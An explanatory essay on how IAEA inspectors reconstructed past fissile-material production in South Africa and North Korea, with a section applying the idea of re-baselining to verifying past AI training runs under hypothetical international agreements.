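# Reconstructing past nuclear production, and what the same would take for past AI training

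## Declarations, completeness and the need for a new baseline

Reconstructing past nuclear production means working out how much plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU) a state made before anyone was inspecting it, and whether any of that material is now missing. Inspectors have had to do this when a state with an existing nuclear programme first came under inspection, and when the evidence behind an earlier inventory stopped being reliable. These two matter most because they are the main explosive materials in nuclear weapons. Plutonium forms when uranium sits in a running reactor, and a reprocessing plant then separates it from the used fuel. An enrichment plant makes HEU by raising the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium from the natural 0.7 percent to 20 percent or more.

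The legal setting is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Five of its parties count as nuclear-weapon states. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an independent organisation in Vienna. A comprehensive safeguards agreement between the state and the IAEA sets the rules of inspection and covers all nuclear material in all of the state's peaceful activities.

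### The initial report

A declaration is a state's formal statement of the material, facilities or activities that an agreement covers. The first declaration of nuclear material under a comprehensive safeguards agreement is called the initial report. Under the IAEA's model agreement, the state must send it within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The report must cover all nuclear material subject to the agreement as of the last day of that month, which excludes material still in mining or ore processing. The IAEA uses the report to set up a single inventory for the whole country, regardless of the material's origin, and keeps it current with later reports and the results of its own inspections. Once inspectors have verified the starting inventory, it becomes the baseline for checking every later declaration.

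The initial report lists the nuclear material a state holds on one day. It does not explain how the material was produced, and the model agreement requires states to keep their records for only five years, so a state may have no records left from its early production. The report also affects where inspectors may go. At first, they may visit any location where the initial report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates that nuclear material is present. Later, routine inspections cover only agreed "strategic points". Leaving a building out of the initial report therefore makes inspectors much less likely to gain access to it.

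Much of the later checking is bookkeeping. A material balance is inputs minus outputs minus stock, where the inputs include whatever was there at the start. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) writes the calculation for one accounting area over one period as:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the difference between the quantity expected from the accounting records and the quantity measured on site. For countable items, such as finished fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. Some MUF is normal for powders, liquids and gases, because every measurement has an error. The IAEA expects an uncertainty in the material balance of about 0.2 percent at a uranium enrichment plant and about 1 percent at a plutonium reprocessing plant.

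The IAEA judges whether a discrepancy is large enough to worry about by comparing it with a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded, allowing for losses in manufacture. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. Measurement errors can be this large. At a plant that separates 800 kg of plutonium a year, a 1 percent uncertainty is 8 kg, or one significant quantity.

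An incomplete initial report is a bigger problem than bad measurement. Suppose a state owns 60 kg of plutonium but declares only 52 kg, and inspectors weigh the 52 kg and confirm it. A year later nothing has moved, so the recorded and measured amounts are both still 52 kg and MUF is zero. It will be zero every year after that as well, because the other 8 kg was never in the records. A material balance can detect only the loss of recorded material, so an error in the baseline does much more damage than an error in any later report.

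### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if everything it lists exists and is as described. It is complete if it includes everything the state should have declared. In the example above, the report was correct but incomplete.

For about twenty years the IAEA mostly checked the first property. Laura Rockwood, who worked in the IAEA's legal office from 1985 to 2013, describes a facility-by-facility system in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2014). Inspectors looked for undeclared production inside declared plants, but did not try to establish that a state had no nuclear material elsewhere. Rockwood dates the change to 1991, when the discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq exposed the flaw.

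*The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a transcript from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), records the later recollections of some of the people involved. An inspector identified only as Demetrius sums up the mood inside the agency: "Correctness is not good enough, completeness is where we need to go." Another speaker, Laura, remembers developing the phrase "correctness and completeness" in the offices of Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general. The group argued over whether correctness already implied completeness, and decided that it did not. They took correctness to mean that a state had what it said it had, and completeness to mean that declared material had not gone astray and that there was no undeclared material or activity.

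Laura doesn't date the discussion, but resolutions of September 1991, which Rockwood quotes, already asked the director general to verify the "correctness and completeness" of South Africa's inventory. Either the discussion came before the resolutions, or the staff were working out how to interpret words that the member states had just adopted. The boundary between the terms has also shifted a little, since Rockwood's article puts the non-diversion of declared material under correctness and Laura's account puts it under completeness. The two agree about the absence of anything undeclared, which is the part that matters here.

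The pair of terms spread quickly. In February 1993 the IAEA's Board of Governors, its 35-member executive body, called it "essential to verify the correctness and assess the completeness" of North Korea's initial report. The choice of verbs looks deliberate, or at least apt, since one can assess completeness but never quite verify it. Two years later the IAEA told its member states that Iraq, North Korea and South Africa had together made it "imperative to update the safeguards system". It counted South Africa as a good experience and the other two as warnings.

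Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014) rejects the argument that a comprehensive safeguards agreement lets the IAEA search for undeclared material, and objects that officials and states understood the agreements more narrowly for two decades. Rockwood answers this line of criticism from the text of the model agreement, which gives the IAEA "the right and the obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material. Its drafters also rejected a proposal to limit inspection to what the state had reported, and that history is hard to rebut. The critics are right that early practice was narrower, and Rockwood agrees, but she denies that the law required it. The dispute matters because, under the narrower reading, a state could answer questions about its declared plutonium and refuse all others.

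### Searching for something that may not exist

Inspectors can check that a declaration is correct by weighing the objects it lists. No measurement can establish that it is complete, meaning that nothing undeclared exists. Inspectors can only search, and report that an adequate search found nothing to contradict the declaration. Blix told the IAEA Board in the 1990s that no safeguards system, however extensive, could give absolute assurance that a state had no undeclared nuclear activities, and the agency today promises only "credible assurances".

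The value of a search that finds nothing depends on how likely it was to find a hidden stock if one existed. Suppose inspectors initially think there is a 20 percent chance that a state has one. If their search had a 90 percent chance of finding it, finding nothing should lower their estimate to about 2 percent. If the search had only a 30 percent chance, their estimate should fall only to about 15 percent. Inspectors would report finding nothing in both cases. Iraq in 2003 is the standard example of a search whose negative result deserved belief. The IAEA acknowledged that it could not prove a negative, looked for signs of a revived weapons programme, found none and concluded with high confidence that there was no such programme, which Rockwood notes was correct.

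The Additional Protocol, whose model text the Board approved in 1997, is a supplementary agreement intended largely to improve the search by giving the IAEA more information and wider access. Under the basic agreement, the main tool for following a suspicion beyond the usual places is the special inspection. The IAEA can request one when the information from the state is inadequate, but any extra access normally needs the state's consent. With the Protocol in force, according to the IAEA, a state also reports on its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research, nuclear-related manufacturing and exports of specified equipment. Inspectors can visit places outside the routine list at 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two hours' notice on a site they are already inspecting, and can take environmental samples there.

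Where both agreements are in force, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. It must first find no sign of diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, or undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. It first drew this conclusion for a state in 1999. The standard is demanding. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 75 of the 137 states with both agreements in force that year received the broader conclusion. For 61 others, the IAEA could conclude only that declared material had remained in peaceful use.

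A state that ran a large programme before it joined the NPT is harder to check, because inspectors must also investigate its past activities. Argentina, Brazil, Kazakhstan, North Korea, South Africa and Ukraine were all in this position in the 1990s. *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*, a 2024 article on methods for reconstructing past production, points out that states have no legal obligation to supply details of their past activities. Yet inspectors need this history to test a state's declared stock. If they can work out what the plants should have produced, they can subtract known uses and losses and compare the result with the declared stock. A declared stock well below that result suggests that some material is hidden.

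The evidence for such a calculation has differed from case to case. In South Africa it came chiefly from operating records, in North Korea from physical samples that contradicted the declaration, and in Libya from suppliers, shipping and interviews. *Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm*, a study of the IAEA's work in those three countries and Iraq, finds that technical capability never limited a mission and that the outcome depended on whether the state wanted to demonstrate compliance. But four cases are few, and willing states also tend to hand over good evidence, so it is hard to separate the effect of willingness from that of evidence.

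### When the baseline has to be rebuilt

A baseline can also fail after inspectors have accepted it. Re-baselining means establishing a new one after the evidence for the old one has been lost or discredited. Ordinary safeguards already provide for this on a small scale. If a container or seal changes unexpectedly, so that someone could have removed material, the state must report it without delay, and inspectors can re-measure the contents to re-establish the inventory. This is manageable for a single store but much harder when the doubt extends to a whole country over several years, as it has in Iran since monitoring was interrupted.

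The same problem could arise in an agreement on artificial intelligence. A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. A training run is the computation that produces or substantially changes the weights. During the run, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the run uses. MIRI's *Summary*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2026 digest of its longer study of verification, treats training compute as a useful though imperfect proxy for what a model can do. This is why many proposals would limit or monitor large training runs.

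Proposals to re-baseline AI agreements concern agreements that do not yet exist. MIRI's discussion assumes that world leaders agree to halt or limit AI development. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of verification that states could build, including security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to chips, and whistleblower programmes. They add that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

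Still, it is easy to imagine two rival states agreeing that neither will carry out a training run above a certain size without telling the other. Each declares its AI chips, which report their own workloads and sign the reports cryptographically to show that they are genuine. This works for two years, until a researcher finds a flaw that would have let anyone with physical access to a chip copy its signing key and forge its reports. Nobody knows whether either state did so. The reports from those two years may all be true, but none can now serve as evidence. Hiding a forbidden one-month run would have required falsifying only about 4 percent of the record.

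The two states now have three jobs, and success at one does not settle the others.

MIRI notes that with current technology, inspectors could almost immediately visit data centres, count the chips there and look for tampering. States can also declare the models they hold, but a chip count does not show that the list of models is complete.

The two states can set up monitoring that works from now on. Baker and colleagues warn that insecure chips may need replacing. They also describe external devices, such as sensors that record power use and taps on the network between chips, some of which engineers could fit to existing hardware. If the two states had installed a second layer of this kind at the start, the flaw in the chips would have done them much less harm.

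The interval before monitoring begins also has to be checked, because chips that are all present today and honestly monitored tomorrow could have trained a forbidden model fourteen months ago. Baker and colleagues divide verification much as the nuclear inspectors did, into checking that declared uses of computing were what the state claimed and checking that there were no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. For the interval, inspectors would have to apply both checks to past computing. One candidate method is compute accounting, which tests whether the declared uses add up to the computing that the known chips could have done. It resembles a material balance, except that there is no closing stock to weigh, because chip time is gone once it has passed and the weights it helped to produce can be copied any number of times.

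The two states might prefer to skip this last job, forgive any violations during the interval and start again from the new count. That would take far less work, and it may be sensible if neither side seriously suspects the other. But model weights do not degrade with time, so if one state did train a forbidden model during those two years, it would still have the model, and the new baseline would be incomplete from the start.

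## South Africa: operating records and the uranium balance

South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991 and signed its comprehensive safeguards agreement on 16 September. Six weeks later it sent the IAEA an initial report that listed several hundred kilograms of HEU from a plant the IAEA had never inspected. This was far more than the country's one research reactor could have used. The IAEA's member states had already asked the director general to verify that the inventory was complete, so a team of senior inspectors had to work out how much HEU the plant could have made since the 1970s.

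The material came from a secret weapons programme that South Africa had just dismantled. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the prime minister approved a limited nuclear deterrent in 1974. The state-owned Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) enriched the uranium and built the first device, and Armscor, the state arms company, built the others. When the government ended the programme in November 1989, the country had six complete devices and the HEU core of a seventh. Technicians then melted down the cores and returned the metal to the AEC. They finished on 6 September 1991, ten days before the safeguards agreement took effect.

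By the date of the inventory in the initial report, the AEC had all the weapons HEU back as ingots, so South Africa could list every kilogram without mentioning the weapons. Waldo Stumpf (1995), who ran the AEC and chaired the committee that supervised the dismantling, argued that the country had no duty to say more, since a state's obligations under the NPT begin only when it joins. The inspectors therefore began verifying the HEU while South Africa had still not told them about the weapons.

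### Fifteen years of operating records

The pilot enrichment plant stood at Valindaba, next to the Pelindaba nuclear research centre near Pretoria. Operators fed it natural uranium as uranium hexafluoride gas mixed with hydrogen. The gas passed through a long series of stages, each of which split it into one stream with slightly more uranium-235 and another with slightly less. The enriched uranium that left the plant was called product, and the depleted uranium was called tails.

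The first stages started up at the end of 1974, the whole plant ran from March 1977, and the first HEU came out in January 1978. In August 1979 the uranium gas reacted with the hydrogen and stopped the plant, and the operators withdrew no more HEU until July 1981. They made low-enriched reactor fuel in the second half of 1986, went back to HEU, and closed the plant in February 1990. A second, larger plant, which began starting up in 1984, made only low-enriched uranium for the Koeberg nuclear power station.

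The AEC first offered the inspectors the pilot plant's operating records, and they asked for more. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the AEC then agreed to provide that plant's accounts and its electricity consumption since 1980, the accounts and operating records of the second plant, and a history of all movements of nuclear material, including imports. It also supplied the annual loss figures it had calculated for its own financial control.

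There were too many records to read closely, so the team checked random samples from the whole set for consistency, then examined in detail the periods when production had fluctuated. The plant's operators could have hidden diverted output by reporting a breakdown, since an idle plant has no product to declare. The inspectors checked whether the feed and product registers, logs of which stages were running and at what settings, electricity use, and papers for transfers between facilities all agreed. A month of hidden production would have used feed and power, so concealing it would have required altering all of these records to match. In PNNL's transcript, Rich, one of the inspectors, remembers having to recreate the fifteen years of operations with hand calculators.

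A forger can also produce records that agree with each other, so the inspectors tested whether the documents were as old as their dates indicated. According to one of them, the IAEA had never done this before. South Africa would not let the originals leave the country but allowed the team to take small samples. The FBI and agencies from other countries dated the paper and ink, and all the results matched the dates on the records. Rich had not doubted the records. After enough time with the logbooks, he had started to recognise the habits of each person who kept them, and he did not think anyone could fake that.

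Dating the logbooks rules out the possibility that they were written in 1991 to deceive the IAEA, but not that an entry made in 1982 was false. By Stumpf's account, however, the government was not seriously considering joining the NPT in 1982, so the operators had little reason to prepare false figures for inspectors they did not expect. This lack of motive is a better argument for the honesty of the records than the age of the ink, but it depends on the dating to show that the records were made before there was a motive to falsify them.

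The inspectors also analysed many samples of enriched and depleted uranium and tried to estimate how much uranium had ended up in waste. Thousands of drums of contaminated filters and other scrap stood on a hill. Random sampling would sometimes have required reaching the last drum in the last row, which was difficult, and there were cobras and pythons among the drums. The inspectors therefore measured what they could and settled for a rough estimate.

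### The uranium-235 balance

The main calculation was a material balance for uranium-235 over the whole life of the pilot plant. Enrichment moves uranium-235 from one stream to another but does not create or destroy it. Whatever entered with the feed must have left in the product or the tails, or gone missing as losses along the way:

uranium-235 in product = uranium-235 in feed − uranium-235 in tails − losses

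An imaginary plant with no losses has made only HEU, using 401.1 tonnes of natural uranium and leaving 400 tonnes of tails. The state declares HEU containing 928 kg of uranium-235. Whether any uranium-235 seems to be missing depends on how much the inspectors think is in the tails.

| | Tails measured at 0.46 percent | Tails measured at 0.48 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 in the feed, at 0.71 percent | 2,848 kg | 2,848 kg |
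| Uranium-235 in the tails | 1,840 kg | 1,920 kg |
| Uranium-235 the HEU should contain | 1,008 kg | 928 kg |
| Uranium-235 in the declared HEU | 928 kg | 928 kg |
| Apparent shortfall | 80 kg | 0 kg |

An error of 0.02 percentage points in the enrichment of the 400 tonnes of tails moves the balance by 80 kg, which is more than three significant quantities. Even a perfect measurement of the HEU would not reduce this error, because it comes from the depleted uranium.

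South Africa's real tails were about this large, and the AEC had not measured them well. It accounted carefully for its valuable HEU but had no formal programme for controlling the quality of measurements on the tails, which were worth little. Thomas Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, explains that the operators filled the storage cylinders in layers, typically five or six to a cylinder, while the enrichment of the tails varied over the years between 0.2 and 0.6 percent. They never mixed the contents, so a sample from one layer might not represent the rest. Published accounts even differ on the number of cylinders, with Stumpf giving more than 270 and Cochran about 600.

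The AEC's own yearly loss figures did not help either, because managers had been unwilling to interrupt production to drain the equipment and had no suitable instruments for measuring the uranium still inside it. The inspectors left these figures out of their evaluation.

In September 1992 the IAEA reported "apparent discrepancies" in the uranium-235 balances of both enrichment plants. But it found "no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete, because the accounting had been so loose that the discrepancies might be measurement errors. This was a fair reading of the data but a weak assurance, because the worse a state has measured its tails, the larger the discrepancy inspectors can attribute to measurement error.

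### The disclosure of March 1993

On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. Two members of the IAEA team were at the AEC that day, still checking whether the inventory was complete. The next day they visited some of the weapons facilities for the first time.

Some passages of the 1992 report read differently after this announcement. At its own request, the team had visited Vastrap, a site in the Kalahari Desert, and found a corrugated metal building about twenty metres wide with a large concrete ramp on the floor. Its hosts said the Air Force used the building as a store and workshop. Stumpf later wrote that in 1987 South Africa had put up a corrugated iron shed over one of its two nuclear test shafts. This was almost certainly the same building. The team reported no evidence of nuclear explosive tests at Vastrap,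 and South Africa never carried one out there.

At Pelindaba the inspectors had also visited Building 5000, which the AEC described as a disused facility for reactor experiments. Cochran thinks early weapons work probably took place there. The 1992 report ended by stating that the IAEA had no other information suggesting undeclared facilities or material.

Yet the finding about the material held up. After the disclosure, the team audited the transfers of HEU between the AEC and Armscor. It concluded that Armscor had returned everything it received to the AEC, and that this material was under safeguards when the agreement took effect. In the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, Olli Heinonen suggests that the HEU figures matched in 1993 because inspectors had added weapons material that South Africa had not reported before. The IAEA's report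 contradicts this, since it compares the plant's output with the amounts already in South Africa's initial report of 1991.

So South Africa had declared all its HEU while hiding what the HEU had been for. The inspectors had a mandate to check whether the list of material and facilities was complete, and they could do that while knowing very little about the programme behind it. Demetrius, the inspector who pressed for completeness in PNNL's transcript, says it was a relief when South Africa admitted the HEU's purpose, because there was too much of it for a research reactor and the IAEA would otherwise have had to raise the matter itself. But he was recalling this years later, and the 1992 report contains no hint of such a suspicion.

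### Matching the weapons to their paperwork

The IAEA now had to confirm that the weapons no longer existed, but few of its staff knew anything about weapons. Robert Kelley (2023), who took part as the one cleared weapons engineer on the IAEA's payroll, describes the work in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*. The weapons investigation took about 30 person-days in the field, while reviewing the uranium figures took hundreds.

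The inspectors checked the HEU by comparing Armscor's dismantling records with the AEC's nuclear accounts, and these were detailed enough to match. For the other hardware, South Africa had kept "build-history" logbooks, which recorded each device's parts, and brief handwritten lists of the systems that technicians had later removed from the deliverable weapons. The team compared the logbooks with the lists, then checked both against the identification numbers on the surviving components. Demetrius remembers spending about four days in a vault cross-checking the papers.

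Many of the political documents were in Afrikaans, which nobody on the team spoke, but a Norwegian inspector worked out the gist of them. South Africa limited how many people could see the design information, so very few could check the comparison.

South Africa's records also had gaps. The country had kept no dismantling records for the first device or the experimental ones, and no record of the natural and depleted uranium that went into the programme, which its staff regarded as ordinary metal. The IAEA could say only that it had found nothing to suggest that substantial amounts of this uranium were missing. Environmental sampling, which became one of the agency's main tools a few years later, contributed little. Samples from a firing site once contained HEU, which inspectors traced to contamination in a workshop that had handled both HEU and natural uranium.

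### The conclusion on HEU

Meanwhile, the team had made four more visits to work on the discrepancy at the pilot plant. It reviewed particular periods of operation and the shutdowns between them, examining many thousands of records. The AEC also supplied technical reports from the plant's years of operation, which described chemical losses specific to its gas mixture and equipment materials. These explanations substantially reduced the apparent discrepancy. In September 1993 the IAEA judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the uranium-235 in the plant's products and tails was consistent with the feed. Neither year's report gave a figure for the discrepancy.

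The IAEA also used the operating records to work out how much HEU the plant could have made, and found this consistent with the declared amount. An enrichment plant can do only a certain amount of separation in a month, and none when it is shut. This test depends much less on the contents of the tails cylinders.

Cochran's estimates suggest how hard it would be to cheat this test. They imply that the plant made slightly under 8 kg of 90 percent HEU in an average month of weapons production. To hide 100 kg, South Africa would have had to disguise about thirteen months of full operation as something else, or under-record its output by about an eighth for the whole period. Logs of stage availability and electricity bills make it difficult to disguise months of operation. Under-recording is harder to exclude, and the electricity data did not begin until 1980, after the plant had made the HEU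 for the first device.

The records also had a gap on the feed side. The AEC withheld the shipping documents for depleted, natural and low-enriched uranium that it had imported outside safeguards, to protect the identity of its past suppliers. This matters because a plant that starts with low-enriched uranium can make more HEU with the same enrichment effort. The inspectors analysed samples and found no evidence that South Africa had used the imported low-enriched uranium as feed, but they could not check the quantities against a supplier's paperwork. Kelley, who was there, considers the restriction reasonable and thinks it did not hinder the inspection.

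### Cochran's case for measuring the tails again

South Africa never published the size of its HEU stock, but in 1993 Stumpf revealed several figures in a talk in Washington. The average enrichment of the tails was 0.456 percent, give or take 0.071 percentage points at one standard deviation. Cochran had learned from other sources that the tails weighed 370,643 kg. Multiplying that weight by the error gives 263 kg of uranium-235, and doubling it for the usual 95 percent confidence gives 526 kg. This was the AEC's own figure for the uncertainty in the HEU product. (Cochran's abstract has 256 kg, apparently a slip.)

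The AEC added that 526 kg was more than five times the actual discrepancy, which must therefore have been under about 105 kg. Cochran guesses that it was at least 88 kg, reasoning that the AEC would otherwise have said "six times". That is thin evidence, and Cochran concedes in a footnote that the true figure could be lower. Cochran also assumes that the store held less HEU than the balance predicted, because a surplus would not have caused concern.

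The AEC maintained that the missing uranium-235 was in the tails. This is quite possible. If the true average enrichment were 0.484 percent instead of 0.456, the tails would hold another 105 kg and there would be no discrepancy. Cochran objected that a better measurement could just as easily lower the average and increase the discrepancy. Until somebody made that measurement, only South Africa could know whether the uranium was in the cylinders or somewhere else. The cylinders still existed and South Africa had offered to analyse them more accurately, so Cochran urged the IAEA or the United States to make sure this happened.

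Cochran seems right about the balance. The article assumes that each South African weapon needed up to 60 kg of 90 percent HEU, or 54 kg of uranium-235. An uncertainty of 526 kg therefore corresponds to nearly ten weapons, more than South Africa ever built. A state could have removed the material for its entire arsenal without producing a statistically significant discrepancy. The critique is weaker against the IAEA's overall conclusion, which also depended on the plant's capacity and the transfer records. Still, *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* agrees that in 1993 the IAEA could not strictly rule out that South Africa had made more HEU than it declared.

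### What remained open after 1993

The IAEA had postponed work on the discrepancy at the second plant, and said in September 1993 that this work would now go ahead alongside regular inspections. The delay was defensible because that plant could not make HEU and reached full operation only about eighteen months before the pilot plant closed, so its output had little time in which it could have boosted HEU production. According to South African History Online, technical assessment continued into 1994, and on 19 August of that year the IAEA confirmed that it had verified the dismantling of the weapons. Kelley reports that the agency officially finished verifying the correctness of the initial report by 1995.

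The waste took much longer. Inspectors spent years on drums of mixed scrap and heavily contaminated filters, and by Kelley's account they did not finish characterising some of the HEU waste until 2012. He calls this an accounting problem and says nobody feared that the weapons programme would return. *Nuclear archaeology* reports that after various wastes were remeasured, the inspectors finally declared the HEU fully accounted for, which is broadly what Cochran had asked for.

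The IAEA first drew the broader conclusion for South Africa for 2010, nineteen years after the initial report. That overstates how long the reconstruction itself took, because the conclusion requires an Additional Protocol, which South Africa adopted only in 2002. But even eight years is a long time for a state with a small programme, surviving records and a standing offer of access "anywhere, any time, any place – within reason", as Stumpf puts it. North Korea, by contrast, refused inspectors access in 1993. Because South Africa supplied both good records and good cooperation, it is unclear from its case how far inspectors would have got with records alone.

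### Keeping evidence and destroying it

The reconstruction was possible only because South Africa had kept its records for far longer than the required five years. If the AEC had kept only five years of records, inspectors in September 1991 would have had them for about the last third of the period in which the plant made HEU, and would have had none from the years when it supplied the first weapons. The IAEA's report says the older files had "fortunately" survived. An agreement that may one day require reconstructing past enrichment or AI training should not depend on records surviving by luck.

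The weapons programme's records, however, were destroyed. The president gave the order on 17 March 1993, and officials finished on 23 March, the day before the announcement to parliament. The weapons had been dismantled long before. Kelley's first lesson from South Africa, Iraq and Libya is that nobody should destroy evidence before a thorough analysis is possible. He writes that the early destruction in South Africa left the inspectors dependent on circumstantial, secondary data.

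The IAEA itself then recommended destroying much of what was left. It wanted South Africa to get rid of any component, photograph or drawing that could reveal the design of the nuclear core, and to keep the archive records for only three months in case of further questions. Demetrius remembers following trucks full of paper into the desert and watching it burn.

There was a good reason for this. South Africa had designed a simple bomb that its makers expected to work without a test explosion, and a surviving set of drawings could save another state or a terrorist group years of effort. The country was also about to change governments. The IAEA was a poor place to store such secrets, since its inspectors came from many countries and had no formal security clearance.

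Kelley's lesson and the case for destruction conflict less over accounting records than over design documents. A future inspector checking the HEU would mainly need dates, serial numbers and weights, and could do without drawings of the core. The two kinds of record overlap, because the weight of HEU in a particular weapon is itself design information. But South Africa could have kept the accounting papers under seal for much longer than three months, perhaps with the most sensitive figures removed.

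Inspectors in Iraq later found a way to preserve records that both sides could trust. In 2003 a French-led team copied the hard drives of trading companies in Baghdad twice and left one copy with the Iraqis under an IAEA seal. The team calculated a digital fingerprint of each drive, which would change if anyone changed a single bit. This method would have let either side show later that the accounting records were unchanged, though it would not have kept a bomb design secret.

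Sealed records can still be lost, and the IAEA did not look after its own. Demetrius's team gave its detailed notes on the weapons to Hans Blix, the director general, whose assistant put them in a safe. The notes passed from one director general to the next, and Demetrius does not know what became of them. Kelley reports that in the late 1990s the agency lost its files on the day-to-day work in South Africa, and that somebody shredded the ones that turned up in 2008. What remains in public is mostly two short reports to the General Conference and the memories of retired inspectors. If new doubts arose about the weapons programme, the IAEA probably could not repeat the comparison that its inspectors made in the vault.

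## North Korea: samples that contradicted the declaration

North Korea, formally the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK), joined the NPT in December 1985, but its comprehensive safeguards agreement did not enter into force until April 1992. It sent the IAEA its initial report on 4 May 1992. By then it had been running a small reactor for six years at Yongbyon, a nuclear complex about 100 km north of the capital, Pyongyang. The reactor used natural uranium as fuel, carbon dioxide as coolant and graphite to slow the neutrons. Britain and France had developed this type in the 1950s to make both plutonium for weapons and electricity. North Korea described its own as a 5-megawatt experimental power reactor.

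An unfinished building nearby, six storeys high and 180 metres long, was a plant for separating plutonium from used fuel. North Korea called it the Radiochemical Laboratory. North Korean officials said the plant had separated plutonium in only one campaign, in the spring of 1990, using damaged rods from the reactor. They said the rest of the first load of fuel was still in the reactor. They showed inspectors the plutonium and the waste from the campaign. They also said their scientists had separated a few grams of plutonium in 1975, from the fuel of a research reactor supplied by the Soviet Union.

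Sources disagree on how much plutonium North Korea declared. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, gives about 100 grams in one place and about 90 in another. *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* gives 84 grams, and May, Braun and colleagues (2001), in *Verifying the Agreed Framework*, describe a piece of metal weighing 62 grams. The figures probably differ mostly because they were measured at different stages. Albright says the rods contained about 130 grams, and that the operators recovered about 90 and lost the rest in waste and equipment. The 84 grams may be a more exact figure for what they recovered, and the 62 grams may be the part they turned into metal. But Jeffrey Lewis, in *North Korean Reprocessing Campaigns*, reports 62 grams separated from about 90 grams in the rods, so this explanation is uncertain.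 Whichever figure is right, North Korea declared roughly a hundredth of a significant quantity.

### Dating the plutonium

In July 1992 inspectors wiped surfaces in and around five glove boxes at the end of the processing line. Glove boxes are sealed cabinets in which workers handle dangerous material through gloves fixed to the wall. Workers used these five to convert freshly purified plutonium from a liquid into an oxide powder. The inspectors sent the wipes to laboratories in Europe and the United States for an analysis that could detect a few femtograms (quadrillionths of a gram) of plutonium. Scientists had recently developed the technique for use in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.

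Plutonium from a reactor is a mixture of isotopes. Most of it is plutonium-239, but a small part is plutonium-241, which decays into a different element, americium-241. Reprocessing removes the americium, so freshly separated plutonium contains almost none, and the amount then grows steadily. The ratio of the two gives the age:

americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = e^(λt) − 1

Here t is the number of years since separation and λ is the decay constant, about 0.0485 per year for a half-life of 14.3 years. For a sample measured in the middle of 1992, the formula gives these dates:

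| Ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 | Age | Date of separation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 year | mid-1991 |
| 0.10 | 2 years | mid-1990 |
| 0.16 | 3 years | mid-1989 |

North Korea's account required the dates to cluster around the spring of 1990. Instead, the samples pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

Albright's worked calculation uses an older half-life value of 13.2 years, which shifts the date of three-year-old plutonium by only about three months. The laboratories' ability to examine individual dust particles mattered much more than the exact half-life. If they had measured a mixture of equal parts one-year-old and three-year-old plutonium, they would have found a ratio of about 0.10 and concluded that all of it came from 1990, as North Korea had declared.

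The method overestimates the plutonium's age if the original purification left some americium behind. Albright also reports that the operators had cleaned the glove boxes with solvents, which could in theory have removed one element more than the other and shifted the dates in either direction. But further IAEA samples from nearby areas where nobody had used solvents showed the same kind of inconsistency.

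A sample's age also shows only when the plutonium was last purified. If the operators had purified their 1990 plutonium again in 1991, it would have dated to 1991 even though they had made no new plutonium. To rule this out, the inspectors needed a property of plutonium that purification does not change.

### Isotopes that did not match

Plutonium-240 forms when plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron, so its share of the plutonium grows the longer the fuel stays in a working reactor. Chemical processing cannot separate one isotope of plutonium from another, so the plutonium that a reprocessing plant extracts from a batch of rods should contain the same share of plutonium-240 as the traces left in the waste.

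The North Korean samples did not match. The plutonium metal contained about 2.44 percent plutonium-240, while the plutonium in the waste averaged about 2.25 percent. One IAEA official told Albright it was as if North Korea had handed over one red glove and one green glove, and the inspectors now had to look for the other two, meaning the waste that matched the metal and the plutonium that matched the waste.

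The difference looks tiny, and May and colleagues caution that it was no "smoking gun". North Korea had said that it processed the rods in three batches. If the batches had spent different lengths of time in the reactor, and the operators had recovered plutonium more efficiently from some than from others, the product and the waste would differ without any undeclared campaign. An invented case with two batches of 50 grams each shows how easily this could happen:

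| | Batch A | Batch B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of plutonium-240 in the rods | 2.1 percent | 2.6 percent | |
| Plutonium recovered as product | 20 g | 40 g | 60 g, at 2.43 percent |
| Plutonium lost to waste | 30 g | 10 g | 40 g, at 2.23 percent |

These results are almost the same as the real ones, and one would expect poor recovery from an early batch when operators are starting up a new plant.

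The dust from the glove boxes is harder to explain this way. According to May and colleagues, the share of plutonium-240 varied from particle to particle and fell into three groups, whereas the metal was uniform. They consider this very unlikely unless there had been undeclared campaigns. North Korea had to explain both the different isotopic mixtures and the different dates. Three declared batches might have left three groups of particles if the operators purified each batch separately and mixed them only when they made the metal, but all three would have dated from the spring of 1990. Repeated purification of one batch could account for several dates but not for several isotopic mixtures.

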